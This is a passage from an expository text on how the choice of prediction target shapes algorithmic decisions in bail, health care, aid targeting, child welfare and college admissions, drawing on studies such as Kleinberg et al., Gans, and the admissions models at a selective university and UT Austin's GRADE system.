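| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout, but total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. A designer who checked only halfway through would conclude that the proxy works well.

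The shared constraint causes the damage. The machine reduces diversity only because diversity takes up space that could go to revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine had to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy would improve only when total value did. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange, because the designer may not know everything the proxy omits. They also prove that a designer can keep increasing total value by revising the proxy often enough, provided the machine wastes no resources and the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most.

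The theorem does not carry over to a system that only ranks people. A clinic that hires on skill alone chooses among candidates as they are, and can't turn some of Dana's ability to communicate into more skill. If skill and communication are unrelated among the applicants, those hired will communicate about as well as the average applicant. If the two have a correlation of −0.3, the top 3 percent on skill will average about 0.7 standard deviations below the applicant mean in communication, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. That is a real loss, but it is limited because the clinic can't hire anyone who communicates worse than the worst applicant.

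The theorem becomes more relevant when people respond to the ranking. A medical student who learns that clinics hire on skill alone can move some of their limited hours from communication to anatomy, much as the teacher with a bonus moved hours from reasoning to drill. An institution with a fixed budget can do the same with money.

### What bail judges may care about

An *omitted payoff* is something a decision-maker cares about that the target leaves out. Omitted payoffs make comparisons between people and algorithms unreliable. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30 percent chance of missing the court date and is the only parent of two small children. The second has a 20 percent chance and no dependants. If the judge releases the parent, an algorithm that predicts missed court dates will appear to have made the better choice by picking the second defendant.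 But if the judge would accept up to 15 extra percentage points of risk to keep the family together, releasing the parent was right, because it added only 10.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to deal with omitted payoffs. It uses 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear. Judges released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date.

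Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For their main simulation, the researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They could also check this assumption because cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are much more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulated jailing more of them, highest predicted risk first, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

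In the simulations, following the model's ranking would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

These gains could be an illusion if judges were pursuing other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran several checks:

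- Judges may worry about new crimes, whatever the law says. The simulated release rule also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes.
- Judges may want to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants. When the researchers required the rule to jail no larger a share of either group than the judges had, or than the group's share of all defendants if that was lower, failures to appear still fell by about 23 percent.
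- New York's law is unusual in ignoring public safety. The researchers repeated the analysis with felony cases from large counties across the country and found a similar pattern.

They also trained a model to imitate the judges, and releasing defendants according to its predictions produced better results than the judges' own decisions. Such a model's predictions reflect any aim that judges pursue consistently on the basis of recorded facts. Its better results suggest that some of the judges' failures came from inconsistency, such as reacting to a defendant's manner or to their own mood.

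The checks make it hard to argue that judges accepted higher flight risk to prevent violence or limit racial disparities, because the model could do better on all three at once. But the checks can't test aims that the records don't measure. A judge may release someone because they would lose a job, need medical treatment or seem likely to be innocent. The imitation test doesn't settle this either. If judges respond to children in the courtroom and the records don't mention children, the imitator can't take them into account, and it will look better than the judges on failures to appear because it leaves out one of their aims.

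In a later test, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to avoid listing the judges' aims. He checked whether a judge's decisions could be explained by any consistent way of weighing two mistakes: jailing someone who would have behaved and releasing someone who does not. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan analysed the same number of New York decisions and found that no such weighing could explain the decisions of at least 32 percent of judges.

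This is stronger evidence against those judges than a simple comparison with an algorithm, because the test allows for a range of values the judges might hold. It still relies on the assumption that some recorded characteristics affect a defendant's risk without affecting how much the judge minds a mistake. The case of the parent of two could violate that assumption if a recorded characteristic is correlated with having children. Passing the test also doesn't show that the other judges made no errors, since it may mean only that some set of values could explain their decisions.

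### How many people the choice affects

If reasonable people can choose different targets or weights, it matters how many people would get a different decision as a result. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured this with the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health data, which is partly synthetic but resembles the hospital's records. They trained models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, then searched for the weights that would rank each patient highest and lowest. A patient's decision is *ambiguous* if the patient would be selected under some weights but not others.

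Nearly 5 percent of decisions were ambiguous in this sense. The researchers also compared all models that predicted a single target almost as accurately as the best one. Switching between these models could change about 2 percent of decisions when the target was total costs and about 1 percent when it was chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore appears to matter more than the choice among good models for one target. The exact size of the difference is unclear, though, because the paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients and the 5 percent as a share of all patients.

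The 5 percent figure understates how much the choice of weights matters for patients who might be selected, because most patients are so healthy that no weighting would select them. When the researchers selected the top 10 percent, more than half of the places went to the same patients whatever the weights, and the rest depended on the weights. The share of places that went to the same patients was smaller when the programme was more selective. A hospital could offer places to the patients chosen under every weighting without argument, and spend its time deciding who should get the others.

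The choice of target changed the share of selected patients who were Black more than it changed how much cost or illness the selected group accounted for, as Obermeyer and colleagues also found when they compared these targets. When several targets serve the stated aims about equally well, choosing between them largely means choosing who gets the places.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 5 percent on total costs, zero on avoidable costs and 95 percent on chronic conditions. This mixture, which they describe as the "best of both worlds", is almost the same as using chronic conditions alone, so most of the benefit came from choosing a better single target rather than combining several.

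### The poorest or those who gain most

Aid programmes usually target the poorest households, but an agency may also want its money to do as much good as possible. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested how far these aims conflict, using a randomized experiment in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave some poor households about $1,000 each. Random assignment let them use machine learning to estimate how much different kinds of household gained from the money and how poor each would have been without it.

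The households in greatest need were often not the ones that gained most. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing recipients by poverty alone is generally unattractive, even for a government that cares a great deal about redistribution.

A government can express how much it cares about redistribution as the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as a household gets richer. For example, one household might live on $1.00 a day and gain $0.20 from aid, while another lives on $2.00 a day and would gain $0.60.

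| How much an extra cent is worth to someone half as rich | Value of helping the $1 household | Value of helping the $2 household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Twice as much | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Four times as much | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The agency should help the less poor household in the first two rows and the poorer one in the third. A model that predicts only poverty, or only the gain in dollars, can't make this comparison, because the answer depends on both numbers and on a judgment about how to combine them.

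The Kenyan result may not hold everywhere. The programme was limited to households with thatched roofs, so even the less deprived ones were poor by most standards. If the experiment had included rich households, dropping poverty as a criterion would look much worse. Gains are also harder to predict than poverty, because nobody observes the same household both with and without the money. An agency without a randomized experiment may do better to predict poverty accurately than to predict gains badly. Some people also think the poorest have a claim to help even if others would benefit more, and that view doesn't depend on how accurately gains can be estimated.

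### Setting the trade-off before or after training

Once an institution has decided how much each aim matters, it can build that decision into the model's training or apply it to the model's predictions afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that it is usually better to apply the decision after training.

Gans's main case concerns two kinds of mistake about one outcome. Suppose a child-welfare agency thinks that missing a child in danger costs 3 and a needless investigation costs 2. It should then investigate whenever the chance of danger is at least

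needless investigation / (needless investigation + missed danger) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

The agency can train an ordinary model to estimate the chance of danger and use 40 percent as its cutoff. Or it can give missed danger more weight during training and use a standard cutoff of 50 percent on the resulting score. If learning took no resources, both methods would lead to the same decisions.

In practice, developers have limited data and computing power, and they discourage models from making extreme predictions. Under these limits, a model learns only the distinctions that its training rewards enough. Gans proves that if weighting the mistakes makes fine distinctions less rewarding, the weighted model will distinguish between people less well.

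Suppose half of all families have a 10 percent chance of danger and half have a 50 percent chance. If a model separates the two groups, the agency investigates the second, and the average loss is 0.65 per family. Now suppose the weighted model mixes up some of the families, so the groups it identifies have true chances of 25 and 35 percent. Neither group reaches the 40 percent cutoff, so the agency investigates nobody and the average loss rises to 0.90. Changing the cutoff can't fix this, because the score no longer contains the information needed to separate the original groups.

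The loss also affects every later decision. If a new director considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the agency with ordinary predictions only has to lower its cutoff to 10 percent, while the agency with the weighted model may have to retrain it.

The theorem depends on conditions that developers can't take for granted. It covers only outcomes with two possible values, and it assumes the ordinary and weighted models can be compared on a single scale from less to more informative. Most importantly, it assumes the weights reduce the reward for fine distinctions. Gans shows that, in the most common kind of weighted training, they do this everywhere only if neither weight exceeds 1. A developer who sets the weight on missed danger to 9 and leaves the other at 1 breaks this condition, and the weighted model could then learn more than the ordinary one. Gans reports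 experimental evidence from other economists that heavy reweighting can reduce learning, but a developer would need to test whether it does so in their own model.

Gans also describes when it can be better to build preferences into the prediction. The argument for adding them later assumes that people use probabilities correctly, and many don't. In a study of radiologists that Gans cites, many overrode confident and accurate AI predictions with their own worse judgments. A cruder score that is easier to use may lead to better decisions if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. This advantage largely disappears if the institution keeps the detailed predictions and shows its staff something simpler, such as a recommendation or three bands of risk.

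Developers often train language models to produce answers that score well on a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Gans finds that this improves the answers if the mixture reflects what users want and stays the same. But if some users want a different mixture, a model trained hard enough on the original one will do worse for them than a system that keeps many candidate answers and picks the best for each user. That system is idealized, since it has perfect information about what each user wants and uses no resources to produce and check the candidates.

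An agency can put off deciding how to weigh several aims only if it has a separate prediction for each. The child-welfare agency can change its cutoff at any time, but if its model predicts only danger to the child, no cutoff will account for how much an investigation would frighten the family or how much the agency's help would achieve.

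## College admissions: many aims and one ranking

Harvard tells applicants that there is no formula for getting in. Harvard College's *What admissions criteria do you use?* lists academic achievement alongside community involvement, leadership, strength of character and the ability to overcome adversity. Many selective American colleges use a similar approach, which they call *holistic review*. Admissions officers read the whole application, including essays and recommendation letters, and judge each applicant's achievements in light of their circumstances.

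Selective colleges typically have about three months to read a large number of applications. In one recent year, Harvard admitted 1,984 of 61,221 applicants, as Lee, Harvey and colleagues report in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024). Many selective colleges have therefore used test scores, and more recently predictive models, to decide which files to read first.

### Aims for a person and aims for a class

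Some of a college's aims concern the individual applicant. In 2018, Harvard College's *What We Look For* listed questions that admissions officers ask about each person, such as what motivates them, how they have used their time and whether they have "reserve power to do more". An officer could try to answer these without looking at any other application, but the answers are uncertain because most applicants are teenagers. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand goals hard choices* points out that many of the relevant qualities can't yet be measured or haven't developed.

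Other aims concern the class as a whole. Harvard also wanted students who would best educate one another, which depends on who else enrolls. An orchestra needs people who play different instruments, and an engineering school has room for only some of the applicants who want to study computer science. Colleges have argued that students learn from classmates with different backgrounds. Many considered race for this reason until 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions violate the Constitution.

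Some considerations belong to both groups. A college may value an applicant's experience of poverty because it makes good grades more impressive, or because the college wants some students in every class who know what poverty is like. Scoring each applicant separately can account for the first reason but not the second, just as scoring interpreters separately can't ensure that one Spanish and one Somali interpreter are chosen.

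### Three possible targets

A college that wants a model to rank its applicants could train it on any of these targets:

| Target | What it captures | What it leaves out | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted first-year grades | Academic success soon after arrival | Character, activities, later years, the mix of the class | Well-prepared applicants and those who will take easily graded courses |
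| Composite score | Several qualities of each applicant, with stated weights | The mix of the class and any quality without its own component | Whoever does well on the heaviest components |
| Past admission decisions | Whatever officers consistently rewarded in the recorded facts | Talent they overlooked and reasons nobody recorded | People like those the college admitted before |

One advantage of predicting grades is that they don't depend on what admissions officers like. An alumnus's child gets no bonus unless having a parent who attended predicts better grades. But academic preparation depends partly on the school. According to federal data cited by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 38 percent of public high schools with mostly Black and Hispanic students offer calculus, compared with 50 percent of all public high schools. A grade model that gives credit for calculus would therefore favour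 applicants whose schools teach it. Test scores have similar gaps, although there is evidence that they help colleges find strong applicants from under-represented groups.

A composite score can include more of what Harvard lists. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Quantifying Holistic Review*, propose one that combines academic performance, essay quality and extracurricular activities. They report that its classifications were right more than 75 percent of the time, but they tested it on invented applicants, so this is little evidence of how it would do with real ones. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that composite targets quickly become unwieldy and that institutions rarely debate them thoroughly.

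Giving less weight to academic results would not necessarily help poorer applicants. Lee, Harvey and colleagues cite research by Raj Chetty and others, which found that applicants from the richest 1 percent of families were more likely to get into a group of highly selective private colleges. The advantage came mostly from athletic recruitment, preferences for alumni's children and higher ratings on nonacademic qualities. Other research has found that the content of admissions essays is closely related to household income. A college that shifted weight from grades to essays and activities could favour the rich more.

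If a college trains a model on its past admissions decisions, it doesn't have to choose weights for its aims. Researchers have studied this approach more than any other in real admissions offices. It isn't predictive optimization, but it raises the same question of whether the target matches the goal.

### Learning from past decisions

*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) uses 13,248 applications to a selective university in 2019–20. The university had sorted the applications into three pools, mainly by test scores. Staff started with the top pool but eventually read every application. The researchers trained a model on 80 percent of the applications to predict who got in, without using SAT or ACT scores. They then compared the model with the university's sorting rule on the remaining 2,650 applications,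 with a top pool of 1,509 for each.

In the table, *legacies* are applicants with family ties to the university, and under-represented minorities are mainly Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants.

| Group | Share of all admitted applicants it contains | Under-represented minorities | Women | Legacies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 100% | 14.6% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| Top pool by test-score rule | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
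| Top pool by model | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Top pool by model without race, sex, income and similar facts | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Admitted applicants | 100% | 26.9% | 45.3% | 9.1% |

The model predicted the university's decisions better than the test-score rule did, even though staff had read that rule's top pool first. If the university is happy with its past choices, the model is a better way to decide which applications to read first. The result doesn't show that the model finds better students, because the researchers judged both methods by those same choices. A model that found excellent applicants whom the staff had overlooked would have done worse on this test.

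Without race, sex and related facts (fourth row), the top pool contained far fewer women and minority applicants, but the share of legacies stayed the same because legacy status was still in the data. A college could therefore remove one of its old preferences from a model and keep another.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied the role of race in 59,833 applications to the same university over four years. They trained a model on three years of decisions, used it to rank the fourth year's applicants, and examined the top fifth. Removing race from the model reduced the share of under-represented minorities in this group from 53 to 20 percent. It raised the average test score only from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share of the group that the university had actually admitted or put on its waiting list hardly changed.

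The study concludes that ignoring race makes the top group less diverse without making it meaningfully stronger academically. The evidence about academic strength is limited. Test scores that start at the 97th percentile have little room to rise, the waiting list reflects the university's own judgement, and there are no data on how well students did after they enrolled.

The results also depend on which decision the model is trained to predict. When the researchers changed the target from "admitted" to "admitted or wait-listed", the model ranked fewer minority, low-income and first-generation applicants at the top, and the top group had slightly higher test scores. They had a legal reason to try this. If race influenced a college's past decisions, a model trained on them could reproduce that influence even without a column for race, and waiting-list decisions may have depended less on race.

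Essays and letters did little to make up for removing race and gender from a model of admissions decisions. In *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) trained models on 14,915 applications to a selective university. Given one admitted applicant and one who was not, the model scored the admitted one higher 88 percent of the time when its inputs included race and gender, and 81 percent when they didn't. Adding essays and letters raised the second figure to only 82 percent. The study used word counts and a simple method for finding topics, so a current language model might extract more useful information from the texts.

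### How stable a ranking is

Lee, Harvey and colleagues also tested how much an applicant's rank depends on chance. They trained the same model 1,000 times, each time on a different random sample of the same past applications. Only 9 percent of applicants were in the top fifth almost every time, and 60 percent were almost never in it. The other 31 percent moved in and out. So more than half of the places in any one top fifth went to applicants whom another version of the model could easily have left out. Without race data, only 5 percent of applicants were in the top fifth almost every time.

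A human committee might be just as unstable, but nobody can test this by having it choose the same class 1,000 times. The university could reduce this instability by averaging many versions of the model, but applicants near the cutoff would still be almost tied.

This instability matters only if the ranking affects who gets in. Staff might read highly ranked files first and run out of places before they reach equally good ones further down, or they might pay little attention to the ranking once they open a file. An experiment at the same university tested whether the displayed score changed their decisions.

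### Do admissions officers follow the score?

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized field experiment on 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. A 10 meant that the applicant's predicted chance of admission was in the top tenth of the pool.

The researchers used the same method to train two models, one on a single year of decisions and the other on that year plus the year before. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. For each applicant, officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it. This let the researchers test the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a worse score than the university might have used anyway.

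The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 percent of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were following the scores. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect of showing the higher score was slightly below zero.

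The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. For applicants with a 4 percent chance of admission, one point would still improve their chances by a quarter. The result is therefore good evidence that the officers weren't simply obeying the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence on them.

The experiment also doesn't show how the officers used the scores. They may have ignored them, or taken them seriously while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Every applicant had a score, so the experiment couldn't test what would happen without scores. The university made it easy to disagree with the model. Its officers were experienced, they saw the score as a rough guide for directing their attention, and no score automatically advanced or eliminated anyone.

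### The University of Texas system

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin gave its model a bigger role. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built GRADE because applications to the department's PhD programme had almost tripled since it designed its review process in the early 1990s. They trained the system on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 to predict whether the committee would admit each applicant. GRADE turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 5, like the reviewers' scores, and listed the applicant's apparent strengths and weaknesses.

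In 2013 the department used GRADE to divide 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Reviewers had to read only the possible admissions in full. They could check the others quickly, in about a fifth of the time, and review them fully if they disagreed with the score. The department spent an estimated 145 hours on reviews instead of 549.

GRADE predicted 87.1 percent of the decisions correctly, but predicting that the department would reject everyone would have been right 84.4 percent of the time. The system was more useful for spotting weak applications, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But the reviewers saw GRADE's scores and gave applicants with low scores less attention, so some of the agreement may have come from the system influencing the committee.

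The model left out publications, awards, the letter writers' reputations and the applicant's undergraduate subject. The developers told reviewers to look for these themselves. In recommendation letters, the model counted words such as "best" and "research" in an applicant's favour and words such as "class" and "programming" against them. It also sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the department's professors.

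Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until its developers gave a talk at the University of Maryland in December 2020. Students objected online that GRADE would repeat past discrimination, and Inside Higher Ed quoted a researcher who was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between groups. The developers replied that when they included race and gender as inputs, the model gave them no weight, which they took as evidence that the committee's decisions were neutral.

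That doesn't follow, because their training method discards any fact that adds little to the prediction once the model has the others. If the model's inputs already showed that an applicant had attended a women's college or a historically Black university, gender or race might have added little. An audit would have had to compare the scores and admission rates of similarly qualified applicants from different groups.

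The university gave conflicting explanations for dropping GRADE. According to the AI Incident Database, the department tweeted on the day of the talk that it had phased the system out because of the potential for bias. A later university statement, published by Texas Standard, said that the department had stopped using GRADE in early 2020 because it had become too difficult to maintain. Both reasons may have played a part, but if the early 2020 date is right, the online protest can't have been the cause.

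GRADE shows that a model trained on admission decisions can learn things other than the quality of the applicants. People who wanted to study artificial intelligence were less likely to get in because the department received so many well-qualified applications in that area, so the model learned to lower their scores. If the department had then hired several new professors in artificial intelligence, it would have wanted more of these students, but a model trained on the old decisions would still have lowered their scores.

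### Why admission is not a property of the applicant

*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) studies this problem in general. A college has limited places, so whether it admits someone depends on who else applies.

Suppose a programme has two places. It gives the first to the applicant with the best English score and the second to the remaining applicant with the best maths score. Hana has 90 in English and 60 in maths, and Ivan has 70 and 85. A third applicant might be either Julia, with 95 in English and 50 in maths, or Kofi, with 50 and 95.

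| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hana and Ivan | Hana and Ivan | Nobody |
| Hana, Ivan and Julia | Julia and Ivan | Hana |
| Hana, Ivan and Kofi | Hana and Kofi | Ivan |

No single score can reproduce these decisions, because it would have to rank Ivan above Hana in the second row and Hana above Ivan in the third. More data about Hana and Ivan would not help, because the programme's rule and their applications stay the same throughout.

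Dong and colleagues use two measures of how much a rule depends on the other applicants. *Instability* is the largest number of existing decisions that can change when one more person applies. In the example it is 1, because a newcomer displaces only one person. *Variability* is the number of admitted applicants who could lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is. In the example it is 2, because the newcomer could displace either Hana or Ivan.

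They prove that a model with a fixed cutoff can exactly reproduce a rule only if the rule's instability is zero. A college that always fills a limited number of places cannot have such a rule. A model that ranks everyone and takes the top of the list can reproduce a rule whose instability and variability are both 1, such as admitting the applicants with the highest test scores. No ranking by individual scores can reproduce a rule if either number is higher than 1.

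Instability can be much higher when a college wants people who complement each other. In one of their examples, a music programme wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Too few cellists apply, so it turns away some good violinists and fills the places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the programme drops two bassists and admits the cellist and one of the rejected violinists, whose application hasn't changed.

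The researchers then measured the effect with data on 199 programmes in New York City high schools. Most of these schools publish their admissions rules, so the researchers could simulate whom each programme would admit from any group of applicants. They trained models on the 2021 applicants and tested them on groups with a growing share of 2022 applicants. The rules stayed the same, so policy changes or inconsistent staff could not explain any errors.

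The models became less accurate as the pool of applicants changed, even for the 2021 students they had been trained on, because some of those students would have had a different result among the new competitors. Programmes that used a single ranking lost hardly any accuracy, while those that filled their places from several lists lost more. In simulations of admission rules with no limit on places, accuracy stayed about the same.

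These are high schools with written rules, so the size of the effect may differ at a college. Colleges that try to balance a class probably have more variable rules, but nobody can simulate them because they aren't written down. New York City avoids the problem by running the schools' actual rules to give families an estimate of their chances, which a college that relies on human judgement can't do.

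The result weakens the case for using past decisions as a target, because an applicant's admission depends on who else is in the pool. If a college rejected strong violinists in a year when it had plenty, a model trained on those decisions will score similar violinists low, even if the orchestra has since lost half its violin section. Training on more years would average over different pools, but the model would still have no information about what this year's class needs.

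Competition may also help explain why the two models in the field experiment disagreed so often, since they were trained on data from different sets of years. Lee, Alvero and colleagues say that differences between the years account for some of the disagreement, but they can't separate this effect from chance.

### What holistic review can hide

Human judgement can consider the whole class, so holistic review suits a college's stated aims better than any of the three targets. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether officers are pursuing those aims. The Texas reviewers also often disagreed about individual applicants. On a scale from 0 to 5, two of them gave scores within 0.2 of each other only about half the time.

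The lawsuit that led to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision revealed that Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as courage and kindness. On average, Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than white applicants but higher academic ratings. Students for Fair Admissions, the organisation that sued, argued that Harvard used the personal rating to hold down the number of Asian American students.

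The two sides' economists disagreed about whether to include this rating in their analysis. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiffs, left it out of his main statistical model because he thought it was biased, and he found that being Asian American reduced an applicant's chances. David Card, for Harvard, included it as a legitimate measure of character, and the penalty largely disappeared. Statistics alone could not settle who was right, because leaving out a fair measure of character would create a false impression of discrimination, while including a biased one would hide real discrimination.

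The trial judge accepted in 2019 that the ratings differed but found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. She thought recommendation letters from teachers and counsellors might explain some of the gap. An appeals court upheld her decision, and the Supreme Court later ruled against Harvard because of its use of race in general. The courts never established that the personal rating was a cover for a quota, but the dispute shows how hard it is to rule this out when a college has no separate measure of character to check the rating against.

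The preference for legacies is easier to see. In the 2019–20 data, legacies made up 3.0 percent of applicants and 9.1 percent of those admitted. They may have had stronger applications on average, so preference may not explain the whole difference. However, a large study by Joshua Grossman and others, cited by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, compared Asian American and white applicants with similar test scores, grades and activities. The Asian American applicants were less likely to get into selective colleges, and preferences for legacies explained part of the gap.

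A college that had to write down a target would find it harder to keep such preferences private. If its composite score gave ten points for having a parent who attended, applicants could see the points, ask what purpose they serve and calculate who would get in without them. A college that couldn't defend the points in public would be under pressure to drop them.

An explicit formula can still hide a judgement inside one of its components. If Harvard had published a formula that gave the personal rating a quarter of the weight, people would still have argued about whether officers rated Asian American applicants fairly. The formula would also have left out circumstances its designers hadn't thought of, such as a year when an applicant had to run the family business.

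A college can get some of the benefit of an explicit target without using one to choose students. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims suggest that staff compare their decisions with a model's predictions to look for blind spots. For example, a college could train one model with legacy status and one without, then have staff review the applicants whose rank changes most. Some of them may have been admitted because of a family connection, and the admissions office would have to decide whether it was willing to defend those decisions.

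## Better targets, several targets, or no prediction

A college that uses a model only to check its own decisions doesn't have to rank everyone by one number. Whether that approach would suit another institution depends on why its target misses the goal. If nobody has stated the aim, people have to agree on one. If the developer wants something the public doesn't, someone other than the developer needs influence over the target. If the decision serves several aims, a single ranking may be the wrong tool. A better measure, such as illness instead of cost in health care, is enough only when people already agree on what to measure.

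### Agreeing on the aim before modelling

Liu and colleagues recommend starting problem formulation before anyone looks at the data, by having the people involved discuss goals, risks and what would count as success. The developer can then justify the target in writing, and a few sentences might be enough. For a care-management programme, the developer could write that the programme should prevent medical crises, so the construct is health need and the target is the number of active chronic conditions next year. The developer could add that the team rejected total cost because it depends on access to care, and that it will reconsider the target if patients with equal scores differ by race in blood pressure or kidney function.

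When a target is explicit, people can examine it and reject it, as happened with a proposed score for allocating donated kidneys. The Life Years from Transplant score (LYFT) would have ranked patients using a prediction of how long they would live after a transplant. According to Wang and colleagues, the proposal failed partly because it would have given patients with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant. Another reason was the score's low accuracy. In 32 percent of pairs of patients, it would predict a shorter life for the one who lived longer.

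The objection about incentives seems weak, because few people would risk kidney failure to improve their place in a queue. But critics could raise both objections before anyone used the score to decide treatment. Stopping the use of a target is also easier than agreeing on a better one.

Consultation takes time, which cuts into the savings that developers promise. It can also fail without anyone noticing. A team may pick the outcome that is easiest to predict and justify it afterward. An institution may hold meetings with the people affected and change nothing, which critics call "participation-washing".

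A clear aim does not resolve a conflict of interest. An insurer that wants to know which patients will appeal has a clear prediction target, but its interests still conflict with theirs. Clarity also does not help a college combine several well-defined aims into one ranking.

### Giving outsiders influence over the target

A public agency has the most influence over a system's prediction target before it buys the system. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies often don't realize they are handing policy decisions to the vendor. An agency could instead name the target in its tender and require the vendor to report who would get different decisions under other reasonable targets.

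Without such terms, people may have to go to court to learn how a system works. In Idaho, disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, had their benefits cut by 20 to 30 percent without explanation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to Liu and colleagues, the state and a private company tried to withhold the assessment instructions as trade secrets. The ACLU and its experts reconstructed the system and found many of its determinations essentially arbitrary. The judge ruled that the state must disclose and test the assessment, but the litigation continued to make sure the state complied.

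The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to document their choices in advance. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must state in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimize for and give reasons for the main design choices. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for most systems in these fields, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

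The documentation would at least help regulators know what to ask about, but it is meant for them, so the people affected may never see it. The duty also doesn't require a good target. A company that supplies a hiring model to an employer could comply by recording that the model predicts who will stay for a year, even if applicants and the public would prefer another target.

Changing what the developer gains from a target can do more than disclosure. Indiana cities that could not keep their ticket money did not write more tickets when revenue fell. In other states, bans on ticket quotas did not reduce ticketing. But new incentives cost money or require legislation, and outside reviewers need expertise and access to the system. Staff who disagree with a target imposed by outsiders may ignore the scores.

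Outside reviewers face the same difficulties as the developer when the aim is vague or has several parts. For example, a review board can forbid a police department from maximizing the number of tickets it writes, but the board still has to decide what counts as a safer road and how many careful drivers the police may stop to make a road safer.

### Several predictions and a human decision

When a decision serves several aims, a developer can keep the predictions separate and leave the final choice to people. A nurse filling places in a care programme could see how ill each patient is likely to become, what avoidable costs to expect and how much the patient would benefit from extra help. The hospital could also set rules in advance, such as requiring a minimum level of illness for entry and reserving some places for patients without a regular doctor. The nurse would then choose a group that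 meets these rules, taking into account anything the predictions leave out.

Each extra prediction needs its own data and validity tests, and predicting who will benefit usually requires an experiment. Human judgement also has a poor record, and Liu and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical predictions matched or beat those of experts. People are more useful when they have information the model lacks or pursue an aim it leaves out.

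*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies an algorithm of this kind, which recommends employment programmes for jobseekers based on their predicted risk of unemployment. Even if the predictions were perfect, assigning programmes by risk might not do the most good, so a caseworker who can tell whom a programme would help most could improve on the algorithm.

Caseworkers may also make little use of the predictions. In an earlier large pilot study that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the most effective programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Some studies find that overworked staff stop responding to recommendations, while others find that they rely on them too much.

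Separate predictions are only as good as the outcomes they predict. If nobody knows what "performance" means, three measures of it can be as arbitrary as one. An institution whose interests conflict with the public's can also give weight only to the prediction that saves it money.

### Judging decisions by their effects

Liu and colleagues propose evaluating the whole decision policy by its effects instead of the model by its accuracy. In their notation, *X* is what an institution knows about a person, *R* is the model's score, *D* is the decision and *Y* is the outcome. The score is supposed to improve the decision, which is supposed to improve the outcome. An accuracy test compares *R* with recorded values of *Y*, so it measures neither improvement.

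Let π(*X*) be the decision that a new policy would make for someone with characteristics *X*, and let *Y*(*d*) be that person's outcome after decision *d*. The effect of adopting the policy is then

effect = E[*Y*(π(*X*))] − E[*Y*(*D*)]

where *D* is the decision the institution makes now and E means the average over everyone concerned. If higher values of *Y* are better, the policy is worth adopting when this difference is large enough to justify its cost.

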